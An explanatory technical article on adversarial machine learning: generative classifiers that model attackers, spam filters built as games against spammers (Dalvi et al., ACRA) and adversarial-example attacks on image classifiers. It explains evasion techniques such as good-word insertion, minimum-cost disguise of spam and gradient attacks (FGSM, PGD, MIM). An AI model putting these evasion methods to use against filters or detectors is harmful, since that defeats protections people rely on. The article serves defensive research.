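# Modelling deliberate manipulation of inputs in generative classifiers

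## Generative classifiers and manipulated inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most methods for building classifiers assume that the inputs they will be used on resemble the examples they learned from. This assumption fails when someone gains from a wrong answer and can change the input first. For example, spammers add innocent words to their advertisements. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) describes fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones.

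One response is to include the manipulation in the model. The model treats either the original input or the manipulation as an unobserved variable, and the classifier chooses a label by weighing the possible originals and manipulations together. This requires a model of how inputs are generated, which discriminative classifiers lack.

### Two ways to build a classifier

A discriminative classifier maps an input $x$ directly to the probability $p(y|x)$ of each class $y$. Logistic regression and the usual image-recognition networks are discriminative. Most predictive systems are too, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

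A generative classifier takes a longer road. It models what the inputs of each class look like, $p(x|y)$, and how common each class is, $p(y)$, and then obtains the answer by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y)\,p(x|y)}{p(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it only rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, suppose 40% of the payments a bank holds for review are fraudulent, and 5% of the fraudulent payments and 40% of the honest ones are small. The probability that a small payment is fraudulent is then 0.4 × 0.05 / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 8%.

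*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates an advantage of generative classifiers with the task of separating stars from galaxies. A generative model has a density for each class, so an astronomer can identify an object that is improbable under both and might be something new. A discriminative model has no density over inputs, so it gives no such warning. This warning is also appealing for security because a tampered input may be improbable under every class, although a careful attacker will try to avoid this.

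*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) describes Ng and Jordan's comparison of logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats features as independent within each class. The discriminative method tended to reach a lower error eventually, but the generative one could approach its own, higher error limit sooner. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) attribute the higher limit to stronger assumptions about the data, because more data will not remove the error that wrong assumptions cause. With plenty of clean data, a generative classifier is therefore often less accurate than a discriminative one, and has to perform better on manipulated inputs to compensate.

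### Latent variables and the evidence lower bound

For a payment that is either small or large, $p(x|y)$ is a table with two entries. For an image it is a distribution over hundreds or thousands of pixels at once, and nobody can write that down directly. The standard way round is to add latent variables, quantities that belong to the model but never appear in the data. Call them $z$. In a model of handwritten digits, $z$ might come to represent slant and stroke width. The model draws $z$ from a simple distribution $p(z)$, and a neural network turns $z$ and $y$ into a distribution over images. Each ingredient is simple, yet averaging over $z$ can produce a very complicated distribution:

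$$p(x|y) = \int p(x|z,y)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The integral for $p(x|y)$ has no closed form because it contains a neural network. Estimating it by sampling $z$ at random works poorly, since almost every sample gives an image nothing like $x$. It would help to know which values of $z$ could have produced $x$, but their distribution is $p(z|x,y) = p(x,z|y)/p(x|y)$, and the denominator is the same integral.

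A variational autoencoder gets past this with a second network, the inference network or encoder. It takes an input and returns an approximate distribution $q(z|x,y)$ over the latent values behind it, typically a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network computes. A single network serves every input, so there is no separate search for each one. The quality of the approximation then enters the mathematics openly. For any $z$, $p(x|y) = p(x,z|y)/p(z|x,y)$. Take logarithms, multiply and divide by $q$ inside, and average over $q$:

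$$\log p(x|y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x,z|y) - \log q(z|x,y)\right]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|x,y)\right)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they coincide. The first term therefore never exceeds the log-probability on the left, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Everything in it can be computed directly or estimated from samples of $z$. Kingma and Welling point out that raising the ELBO approximately raises the probability that the model assigns to the data and also pulls $q$ towards the true distribution of $z$.

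The classifier computes the ELBO for each class, adds $\log p(y)$, and picks the class with the largest total. The ELBO is only a lower bound, and its gap from the exact value may differ between classes. Suppose the true log-probabilities are −100 for class A and −102 for class B, with gaps of 4 and 1. The bounds are then −104 and −103, so the classifier wrongly picks B. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that $q$ is usually a Gaussian with independent components, chosen for simplicity and efficiency, but that the bound is tight only where $q$ matches the true distribution. Training narrows the gap on inputs like the training data, but the gap may not stay narrow on inputs built by an adversary, who can therefore attack the inference network too.

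### The original input and the observed input

From here on, $x$ is the original input, as it was before anyone altered it, and $x'$ is the observed input, the one that the classifier receives. Clean training data give $p(y)$ and $p(x|y)$. The quantity that matters in use is $p(y|x')$. A classifier built without an adversary in mind simply puts $x'$ where $x$ should go. A classifier that allows for alteration has to consider every original that could have ended up as $x'$:

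$$p(y|x') \;\propto\; p(y) \sum_{x} p(x|y)\,p(x'|x,y)$$

This is the general formula for the subject (for continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral). *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) gives it with an extra factor for how serious each kind of mistake is. Each term multiplies the probability that class $y$ produces the original $x$ by the probability that this original is turned into $x'$. The last factor, $p(x'|x,y)$, is the attacker model. If nobody alters the inputs, it is one when $x = x'$ and zero otherwise, and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

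In the bank example, suppose fraudsters now disguise 80% of their large payments as small ones, while honest customers change nothing. The share of fraudulent payments that arrive small rises from 5% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8, or 81%, while the share of honest payments that are small stays at 40%. A small payment is now fraudulent with probability 57%, but a classifier that does not model the manipulation still reports 8%. Because 57% is above the 40% prior probability of fraud, a small payment has changed from evidence of honesty to evidence of fraud.

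The sum is easy here because there are only two possible originals. A spam data set that Gallego Alcalá uses has 54 yes-or-no features, which gives $2^{54}$ possible originals, about 18 million billion. One way to shorten the sum is to include only originals within some distance of $x'$. If the attacker can change at most two features, 1,486 candidates remain.

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) uses a different method, which also suits discriminative classifiers. It draws plausible originals from $p(x|x')$ and averages the ordinary prediction $p(y|x)$ over them. The average equals $p(y|x')$ only if $x'$ carries no further information about the class once $x$ is known. In the bank example, $x'$ does carry further information. Averaging gives a disguised large payment a 51% chance of being fraudulent, the rate among all large payments, although the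 disguise alone proves fraud. It gives a small payment a 31% chance instead of 57%. In the paper's own set-up, only some classes have a reason to attack, so $x'$ again carries extra information about the class. The paper's sampler draws a class for each candidate original and then discards it. Counting those classes instead would recover the exact answer.

### Corruption and manipulation

Both accidents and attacks turn $x$ into $x'$, and the general formula covers both. The difference lies entirely in the last factor.

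Corruption is an accidental change, such as sensor noise or blur, that serves nobody's aim. Its distribution depends on the original alone, so $p(x'|x,y)$ shrinks to $p(x'|x)$. Imagine that a fault in the bank's software records 80% of large payments as small, whoever made them. A small payment is then fraudulent with probability 38%, almost the 40% that held before anyone looked. The fault has washed out most of the evidence, whereas the fraudsters turned the same evidence round. (Real accidents are not always so tidy. Blur falls more often on things that move fast, which ties it to the class, but it still takes no notice of the classifier.)

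Manipulation is a deliberate change to an input by someone who gains from a wrong classification. It depends on the input's class, because the adversary gains only when certain classes are misclassified. Naveiro and colleagues, like much of the security literature, assume that the adversary alters malicious inputs and leaves innocent ones alone. Manipulation also depends on the classifier. In their model, the adversary chooses the change with the highest expected utility, weighing the gain from misclassification against the effort or expense of the change, so he must estimate what the classifier will decide. But the classifier's decision depends on an estimate of what he will do, which leads to a regress of estimates about estimates. Naveiro and colleagues stop the regress at the level where no more information is available and use a vague distribution there.

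The real difficulty in modelling manipulation is that acting on an estimate can make it out of date. A measurement of a faulty sensor taken this year can still be used next year. But once the bank starts to distrust small payments, the fraudsters have a reason to stop splitting large ones, and the figure of 80% no longer holds.

It often helps to give the manipulation a variable of its own, $m$, which might stand for a word added to a message or a shift of three pixels. The attacker model then splits in two:

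$$p(x'|x,y) = \sum_m p(x'|x,m)\,p(m|x,y)$$

The first factor describes what a given manipulation does to an input, and the second describes when the adversary chooses it. Some models omit $x$ and generate the observed input $x'$ directly. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) uses the factorisation $p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x'|y,z,m)$, where $z$ covers causes the adversary cannot change, such as writing style. Setting $m = 0$ means there was no manipulation, so the original input is what the same $y$ and $z$ would have produced at $m = 0$. The ELBO still applies, but the inference network must estimate both $z$ and $m$. Because $p(m)$ does not depend on the class, this prior does not model the adversary's motives.

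### Adversarial examples

The best-known manipulations are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Gallego and colleagues trained a fairly simple network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99% of them correctly. A basic attack cut its accuracy to 62%. In one example, the original and altered images both look like a 2 to a person, but the network classifies the altered one as a 7 with high probability.

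Researchers usually limit the attacker to a perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$). The altered image is $x' = x + \delta$, and the size of $\delta$ may not exceed $\epsilon$. Size can be measured by the $L_0$ norm, which counts the pixels that change, the $L_2$ norm, which is straight-line distance, or the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The same $\epsilon$ allows very different attacks under different norms, so a robustness figure means little without both its norm and its $\epsilon$. For example, on an image of 28 by 28 pixels, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.1 each, which is an $L_2$ distance of 2.8.

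Two attacks are standard tests, and both follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed distance from the original.

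Both require access to the classifier's inner workings, known as white-box access. Gallego and colleagues call that assumption debatable in most security settings, where each side hides what it can. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. The two positions are compatible, since testing a defence only against weak attackers shows little, but a model of what real attackers do should not assume they all have perfect knowledge.

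An attack that always returns the same $x'$ for a given $x$ and $y$ puts all the probability of the general formula's last factor on one point. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) describes a softer version. It starts with a uniform distribution over all perturbations within the budget, then reweights it so that perturbations that disrupt the classifier's prediction get high probability and those that leave it unchanged get low probability. Without the reweighting, the perturbation is random noise that is the same for every classifier, so corruption and attack can share a budget and differ only in how they distribute probability within it.

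The budget is a convenience and does not define which changes are harmless. Shifting a digit a few pixels sideways changes many pixel values but leaves it the same digit, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues define a valid manipulation by its causes instead of its size.

All of this concerns changes to inputs at test time, which the security literature calls evasion attacks. It does not cover poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the training data or the model itself. Poisoning needs different treatment because the general formula assumes that $p(y)$ and $p(x|y)$ come from untampered data, and poisoning corrupts those terms.

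## Spam and malware filters that model the attacker, 2004 to 2024

By 2004 spammers had learned how to beat naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. Some broke up telltale words with stray punctuation. Others added words typical of ordinary mail, which researchers call good-word insertion. Whenever filter operators countered one trick, spammers moved on to another. Methods for data that drift over time already existed, but they assume that the drift is unrelated to the classifier, whereas spammers change their messages in response to it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set out to automate part of the work of countering spammers. Naveiro and colleagues later built on it in a paper that reused the title.

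### The game between filter and spammer

Dalvi and colleagues describe filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In their experiments, the filter scores 1 for a correct decision, −1 for letting a spam message through, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for blocking a genuine message. The spammer, who can alter only his own messages, scores 20 when a spam message gets through and loses points for each change he makes to it.

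Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every possible change to a message has a cost of either one unit or infinity, but finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player knows. The general game also has too many strategies to search. With only five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages and about 4.3 billion possible filters, one for each way of dividing the messages into spam and innocent mail. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which real spammers don't do.

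They therefore studied a game of three moves. First, the designer trains a naive Bayes filter on untampered mail, assuming that no one will try to evade it. The spammer then finds his best reply to that filter, and finally the designer changes the filter to the best reply to him. The spammer does not foresee this last move, so he does not adapt to the corrected filter.

### The cheapest disguise

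Because naive Bayes treats words as independent within each class, the evidence from each word simply adds up. Write $+$ for spam and $-$ for innocent mail, and let $x_i$ record whether word $i$ is present. Then

$$\log\frac{p(+|x)}{p(-|x)} = \log\frac{p(+)}{p(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{p(x_i|+)}{p(x_i|-)}$$

The filter blocks the message if this total is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The spammer has to bring the total down to the threshold with as little effort as possible.

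A word that appears in 10% of spam and 60% of other mail adds log(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, to a message's spam score when it is absent and log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, when it is present. Inserting the word therefore lowers the score by 2.6, so a spammer whose message is 5 above the threshold needs to insert two such words to get it through.

If every added word costs the spammer the same, he starts with the words that lower the spam score most and stops when the message passes the filter. If the costs differ, for example because he pays by the character, the choice is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by rounding each word's contribution to the score to a point on a grid. They can then solve the problem for the first word, use that answer to solve it for the first two, and so on.

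They call the result the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it only if the filter would otherwise block the message and the disguise costs less than he gains by getting through. He leaves a message unchanged if it is so blatant that any disguise would cost more than that.

### The corrected rule

The attack leaves most of the filter's model intact. Spam is as common as before, and innocent mail looks as it always did. Only the probability of seeing a given message from a spammer changes. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends when his original is $x$. The new probability is

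$$p_A(x'|+) = \sum_{x \neq x',\; A(x)=x'} p(x|+) \;+\; I(x')\,p(x'|+)$$

The sum covers the originals that the attacker would disguise as $x'$. The last term covers the case where $x'$ is itself the original, and $I(x')$ is 1 if he would send it unaltered and 0 otherwise. This is the general formula of the previous section with an attacker model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The filter uses $p_A(x'|+)$ in place of $p(x'|+)$ and otherwise works as before.

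Checking every possible original would take too long, but the filter can rule out many of them by assuming that the spammer chooses the lowest-cost disguise. Every change has a cost, so this disguise contains no unnecessary changes, and undoing any one of them must push the message back over the threshold. If removing a word from $x'$ would still leave it below the threshold, the spammer did not add that word. Dalvi and colleagues also prove that if $x'$ is the lowest-cost disguise for an original several changes away, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for the originals in between. The filter can therefore start with originals one change away and combine only the changes that pass this test. In practice, counting only the one-change originals was enough for good decisions.

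### One word, worked through

Suppose that 40% of mail is spam and that the filter looks only at the word from the example above, which appears in 10% of spam and 60% of other mail. With no manipulation, spam containing the word makes up 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of all mail, and other mail containing it makes up 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A message with the word is therefore spam with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 0.10.

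If spammers add the word to half of the spam that lacks it, the word appears in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of spam and still in 60% of other mail. The probability of spam given the word rises to 0.22/(0.22 + 0.36), or 0.38. If an accident instead adds the word to half of all mail that lacks it, for example because a faulty mail program appends a standard footer, the word appears in 55% of spam and 80% of other mail. The probability is then 0.22/(0.22 + 0.48), or 0.31.

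| | No manipulation | Spammers add the word | Chance adds the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Word absent | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The two models differ more sharply in the bottom row. Chance insertion halves both the spam and the innocent mail that lack the word, so the odds stay the same. Spammers add the word only to spam, which leaves less spam without it and the same amount of innocent mail. A message without the word is therefore more likely to be innocent than it would be under chance insertion.

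Suppose each filter blocks any message whose probability of being spam is above one half. The ordinary filter blocks all messages without the word and is right 72% of the time on clean mail, but 54% of the time under attack. A filter that models the insertions as accidents blocks the same messages. The filter with the attacker model blocks nothing, because the spam probabilities it calculates, 0.38 and 0.43, are both below one half. It is right 60% of the time.

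That is better than 54%, but a filter that blocks nothing is useless. The attack has destroyed nearly all the evidence the word used to provide, and modelling the attacker cannot restore it. Doing so can only stop the word from misleading the filter, which must then rely on other words to identify spam. The correction also reduces accuracy if the spammers never add the word, because the corrected filter still blocks nothing and gets 60%, while the ordinary one gets 72%.

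### Results, and what happens when the game goes on

Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter on two collections of email. The larger, Ling-Spam, holds 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

With the penalty for blocking genuine mail set at 10, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before any attack. Once the spammer could add 20 words, it missed all 481, while the corrected filter missed 93. When the additions were measured in characters instead of words, naive Bayes missed 477 and the corrected filter 94. Synonyms were harder to undo, with naive Bayes missing 408 and the corrected filter 164. The spammer has no reason to disguise messages that already get through, so when the corrected filter missed only 93 or 94, it was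 catching practically everything he had disguised.

The spammer in this experiment behaves exactly as the filter's model assumes. He has the same costs as the modelled spammer, computes the same minimum-cost disguise, and assumes that the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. The results therefore show how much a correct attacker model helps, but not how well the filter would do against real spammers.

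Dalvi and colleagues also played the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, and the filter then corrected for the new attack. The corrected filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game did not converge, and the filter's average score alternated between two values.

The cause is a cycle in the words spammers use. Spammers add the most innocent words, which makes those words common in spam. The next model no longer treats them as innocent, so spammers drop them. The words become rare in spam again, the model after that treats them as innocent, and spammers return to them.

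### What each side knows about the other

The three-move game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and gains, which game theorists call common knowledge. It also assumes that the spammer knows every probability in the original filter. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, although they thought each player could make a rough guess, and they left imprecise knowledge for future work.

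In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected to the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, arguing that no attacker does. Their attacker has to learn about the classifier by sending test messages and seeing which ones it blocks. They found that linear classifiers, including naive Bayes, are still vulnerable. Their model of the spammer is more realistic, but it does not help anyone build a filter.

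Naveiro and colleagues addressed the filter designer's uncertainty about the spammer. Their method, ACRA, comes from adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision theory for advising one side in a conflict. The analysis treats the opponent's choices as random, even if the opponent is perfectly rational, because the adviser does not know the opponent's preferences or beliefs and has to assign probabilities to them.

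### The ACRA decision rule

The filter sees $x'$ and has to choose between blocking and passing it. Let $u(d,y)$ be the value of decision $d$ when the true class is $y$, where $d = +$ means treating the message as spam. The best decision maximises expected value:

$$\sum_y u(d,y)\,p(y|x') \;\propto\; \sum_y u(d,y)\,p(y)\,p(x'|y)$$

Nobody alters innocent mail, so $p(x'|-)$ comes straight from clean training data. For spam, the filter has to add up every original that could have led to $x'$. Let $\mathcal{X}'$ be the set of those originals, including $x'$ itself, and let $p(x \to x')$ be the probability that a spammer with original $x$ chooses to turn it into $x'$. Then

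$$p(x'|+) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}'} p(x \to x')\,p(x|+)$$

Substituting this and comparing the two decisions gives the rule. The filter blocks the message when

$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}'} p(x \to x')\,p(x|+) \;>\; \frac{u(-,-)-u(+,-)}{u(+,+)-u(-,+)}\cdot\frac{p(-)\,p(x'|-)}{p(+)}$$

The first fraction on the right depends on the values assigned to correct and incorrect decisions. If a correct decision is worth 1, missed spam −1 and a blocked genuine message −10, the fraction is 11/2. The filter then blocks only messages that are at least 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not, a spam probability of about 85% or more.

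If the filter's designer knew the spammer's costs and beliefs exactly, every $p(x \to x')$ would be zero or one, and the sum would reduce to the rule of Dalvi and colleagues. A wrong zero does a lot of harm in that rule because it removes the true original from the sum. ACRA uses probabilities between zero and one, which allow for the spammer acting slightly differently from how the designer would have acted in his place.

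The fractions come from simulation. A spammer with original $x$ compares all the changes open to him, including no change. Suppose he thinks that the filter will block the result of change $a$ with probability $q_a$. His expected utility is

$$q_a\,u_A(\text{blocked},a) + (1-q_a)\,u_A(\text{passed},a)$$

where $u_A$ includes the cost of making the change. The filter's designer knows neither $u_A$ nor $q_a$, and so gives each a probability distribution. A computer draws one set of values, finds the change that would be best for a spammer with those values, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated spammers turn $x$ into $x'$, then $p(x \to x')$ is 0.3.

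In their spam filter, Naveiro and colleagues assume that the spammer gains about 5 from a message that gets through and loses about 5 from one that does not. Each word he adds subtracts between 0.4 and 0.6 from that result. His appetite for risk is also random. The distributions for these quantities are narrow, so most of the uncertainty in the experiment is about what the spammer believes.

### Beliefs about beliefs

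The spammer's belief $q_a$ is the hardest quantity to model because it is a belief about the filter, and the filter's decision rule depends on the probability of each attack. This leads to the regress described in the previous section.

In the spam experiments, Naveiro and colleagues stop the regress of each side modelling the other almost at once. For each message, they calculate a rough probability $r$ that it is spam, giving full weight to every spam message that could have been altered to produce it, as if the spammer were certain to make that change. They then draw the spammer's belief from a distribution centred on $r$ whose spread can be adjusted.

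In the one-word example, $r$ is 0.53 for a message with the word, but the correct figure is 0.38 if half of the spammers add it. The shortcut overstates the suspicion because it counts each original message in full towards every message that it could become. The spread around $r$ has to cover both this error and the designer's other uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs. Stopping here is crude, but the designer has to stop somewhere, and the oscillating words in the repeated game suggest that more levels would not necessarily lead to a stable answer.

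### The Spambase test

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. They represented each email with 54 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the email contains a particular word. They trained on three quarters of the emails, attacked the spam in the remaining quarter, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word to each message. To make the spammer as well informed as possible, they gave the simulation the true probability that each altered message would be blocked.

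Attacks using a single word seriously weakened naive Bayes. In a run that counted missed spam and blocked genuine mail as equally bad, its accuracy under attack was 76%, and it missed half of the spam. ACRA reached 92% accuracy, missed 18% of the spam and blocked 2% of genuine mail. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 90% in the main experiments but declined as the designers made the filter less certain of the spammer's beliefs.

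ACRA was then tested with a somewhat wrong model of the attacker. The filter still centred the spammer's beliefs on its own estimate, but the actual spammer's beliefs differed from that estimate at random. ACRA stayed above 89% when these errors had the kind of distribution it assumed, and above 87% when they had a different one. It was compared with a filter that fixes the spammer's beliefs at a single value, as common knowledge requires. The two filters performed alike against a spammer close to that value, though ACRA did slightly worse there when it allowed for too much uncertainty. ACRA did better against spammers further from that value.

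This is good evidence that ACRA can work without the spammer's exact beliefs. But only the beliefs varied. The spammer still altered only spam and added at most one word, as the filter assumes. If a spammer also removes words, the original messages are not in $\mathcal{X}'$, and the filter gives them no weight however large the spread is.

### Why it beat naive Bayes on clean mail

ACRA was also more accurate on attacked mail than naive Bayes was on unattacked mail. Dalvi and colleagues had seen a similar, seemingly odd effect in 2004, when their corrected filter blocked none of the genuine Ling-Spam messages under word insertion and naive Bayes blocked one or two.

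The bottom row of the table shows why. Adding a word lowers the spammer's payoff by about 0.5 but may turn a loss of 5 into a gain of 5, so he almost never sends a spam message unchanged. Naive Bayes blocks a genuine email that reads like an advertisement because spam often looks like that. ACRA lets it through because it takes into account that a spammer would have padded such a message. Most of the improvement came from genuine mail of this kind, although ACRA also missed slightly less spam when it had a precise model of the spammer.

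Naveiro and colleagues mention that false alarms may also have fallen because allowing for an adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. That may contribute, but the padding argument explains the fall directly.

ACRA's advantage exists only while spammers keep attacking. The comparison tests ACRA on attacked mail and naive Bayes on clean mail, so ACRA could always use the spammer's habits as evidence. If spammers stopped padding their messages, ACRA would rate their plain advertisements as unlikely to be spam. The one-word filter lost 12 percentage points in that situation.

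### The number of possible originals

ACRA requires a lot of computation because it simulates the spammer's decision separately for each possible original of a message, and a message with $n$ yes-or-no features has up to $2^n$ possible originals. Knowing that the spammer only adds words greatly reduces this number. A message that contains 10 of the 54 words has 11 possible originals if the spammer adds at most one word, 56 if he adds at most two, and 1,024 if he can add any number.

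Naveiro and colleagues reduced the computation further by sampling. The filter draws some of the originals, favouring those that are more common in spam, and estimates the sum from this sample. It can stop early once the estimate is safely above the threshold. With half as many draws as originals, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.5%, and the typical message took half the time. With a tenth as many draws as originals, accuracy fell to 84.1%, still well above naive Bayes. The calculations for different originals are independent, so running them in parallel on a 16-core processor made the filter almost five times as fast again.

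These savings made it practical to test two added words, on three collections of email:

| Two words added | ACRA accuracy | Naive Bayes accuracy | Spam missed by ACRA | Spam missed by naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 90% | 72% | 19% | 60% |
| Enron-Spam | 82% | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | 96% | 80% | 6% | 100% |

Naive Bayes's 80% accuracy on Ling-Spam is lower than the 83% that a program would achieve by passing every message, since five sixths of the messages in that collection are genuine.

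### Beyond generative classifiers: sampling the originals

ACRA needs a generative classifier because its rule uses $p(x|+)$ and $p(x'|-)$, but good-word insertion threatens other classifiers too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on four standard classifiers trained on Spambase. Gallego and colleagues extended ACRA's approach to any classifier that outputs class probabilities by averaging its predictions over originals drawn from $p(x|x')$, as the previous section described.

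There is no known formula for $p(x|x')$, but rejection sampling can draw from it. The program draws an original from the distribution of clean data and simulates what an attacker would do with it, using random utilities and beliefs as in ACRA. If the result is $x'$, the program keeps the original. Otherwise it draws another. The kept originals follow $p(x|x')$.

This works well with one feature, but with dozens the program could run for a very long time before a simulated message matched $x'$ exactly. Gallego and colleagues therefore use approximate Bayesian computation, which accepts an original if the simulated result is close enough to $x'$. A looser tolerance yields more accepted originals in the same time, but some of them could not have produced $x'$.

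Averaging predictions over the samples, however good they are, ignores what the manipulation reveals about the sender, as the bank example in the previous section showed. In the one-word spam example, averaging gives a message with the word a spam probability of 0.26, when the correct figure is 0.38. It gives a message without the word 0.60, as if no spammers altered their messages, when the correct figure is 0.43. Averaging therefore misses the evidence that ACRA used to release genuine mail that looked like spam.

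Even approximate sampling has to start afresh for each new input, which is too slow for large problems, so Gallego and colleagues move the work to the training stage. They simulate attacks on the training examples and fit the classifier to the results, so that it can classify a new input in one pass without searching for originals. The approach is close to adversarial training, except that the attacks come from a model that includes uncertainty about the attacker. An operator who learns something new about the attacker has to retrain this classifier, whereas ACRA needs only a quick adjustment to its distributions.

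Gallego and colleagues published the journal version in *Statistical Science* in August 2024, with malware detection, automated driving and fraud detection as motivating applications. It keeps both methods, using approximate Bayesian computation during operation and the training-stage method for large problems. *Adversarial AI for Healthcare Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper for the World Statistics Congress, applies adversarial risk analysis to medical fraud, where most existing detection methods assume that the data are clean and legitimate. Fraud is a natural next case because the people who submit claims can also shape the data. As with spam, the attack probabilities come from assumptions about what the adversary wants and believes. Whether they could be estimated from data instead is a separate problem.

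## Deep generative classifiers under attack, 2018 to 2020

The spam filters in the previous section handle a few dozen yes-or-no features, but an image has far too many possible originals for that approach. In 2018, two research groups tried generative image classifiers without an attacker model. Variational autoencoders had made it practical to learn $p(x|y)$ for images, and both groups hoped that a good enough model of each class would be hard to fool.

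Images of cats occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, a region called the data manifold. Researchers commonly conjectured that adversarial examples lie off this manifold, in which case a generative classifier's class densities should reveal them. A photograph of a cat altered to pass as a dog should still be improbable as a dog, because it lacks most of a dog's visual features. If the image is improbable under every class, the operator can reject it.

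These classifiers have no variable for the manipulation, so their tolerance for altered inputs comes from the decoder, the network that turns latent values into an image. In the model, a real image is the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise in each pixel, and a small perturbation counts as slightly more noise. This noise has the same distribution for every class and does not depend on the classifier, so it represents random corruption rather than a deliberate attack.

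### Seven models compared

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, combined a variational autoencoder with Bayes' rule and called the result a deep Bayes classifier. They also asked whether it matters how the image, the label and the latent variable $z$ depend on one another. In their GFY model, $z$ depends on the label, and the image depends on both. In GBZ, the label and the image each depend on $z$ alone. The B stands for bottleneck, because the label and the image are connected only through $z$. For comparison, they included three discriminative latent-variable models, whose names begin with D.

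To classify an image, the program draws ten values of $z$ from the encoder for each class and computes

$$\log p(x',y) \approx \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x',z_k,y)}{q(z_k|x',y)}$$

with $K = 10$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the encoder's preference for some values of $z$ over others, a technique called importance sampling. With enough samples the estimate approaches the true log-probability, whereas the ELBO keeps its gap however many samples it uses. Ten samples give a noisy estimate, though, and this later turned out to matter.

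All the models classified at least 97% of clean MNIST digits correctly. The table gives their accuracy when an attacker with full access to the classifier could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a variant of PGD in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps.

| Model | Factorisation | FGSM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
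| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z)$ | 62.0% | 32.5% | 5.6% |
| GBY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z)$ | 47.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | 38.9% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| GFY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | 46.5% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| DBX | $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z)$ | 58.1% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| DFX | $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DFZ | $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

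The table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that generative classifiers are generally more robust than discriminative ones. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. GBZ, which looked like the best generative classifier, has 32.5% accuracy under PGD but only 5.6% under MIM with the same budget, so the PGD figure greatly overstates its robustness. The most robust model under MIM is DBX, which is discriminative but has a bottleneck.

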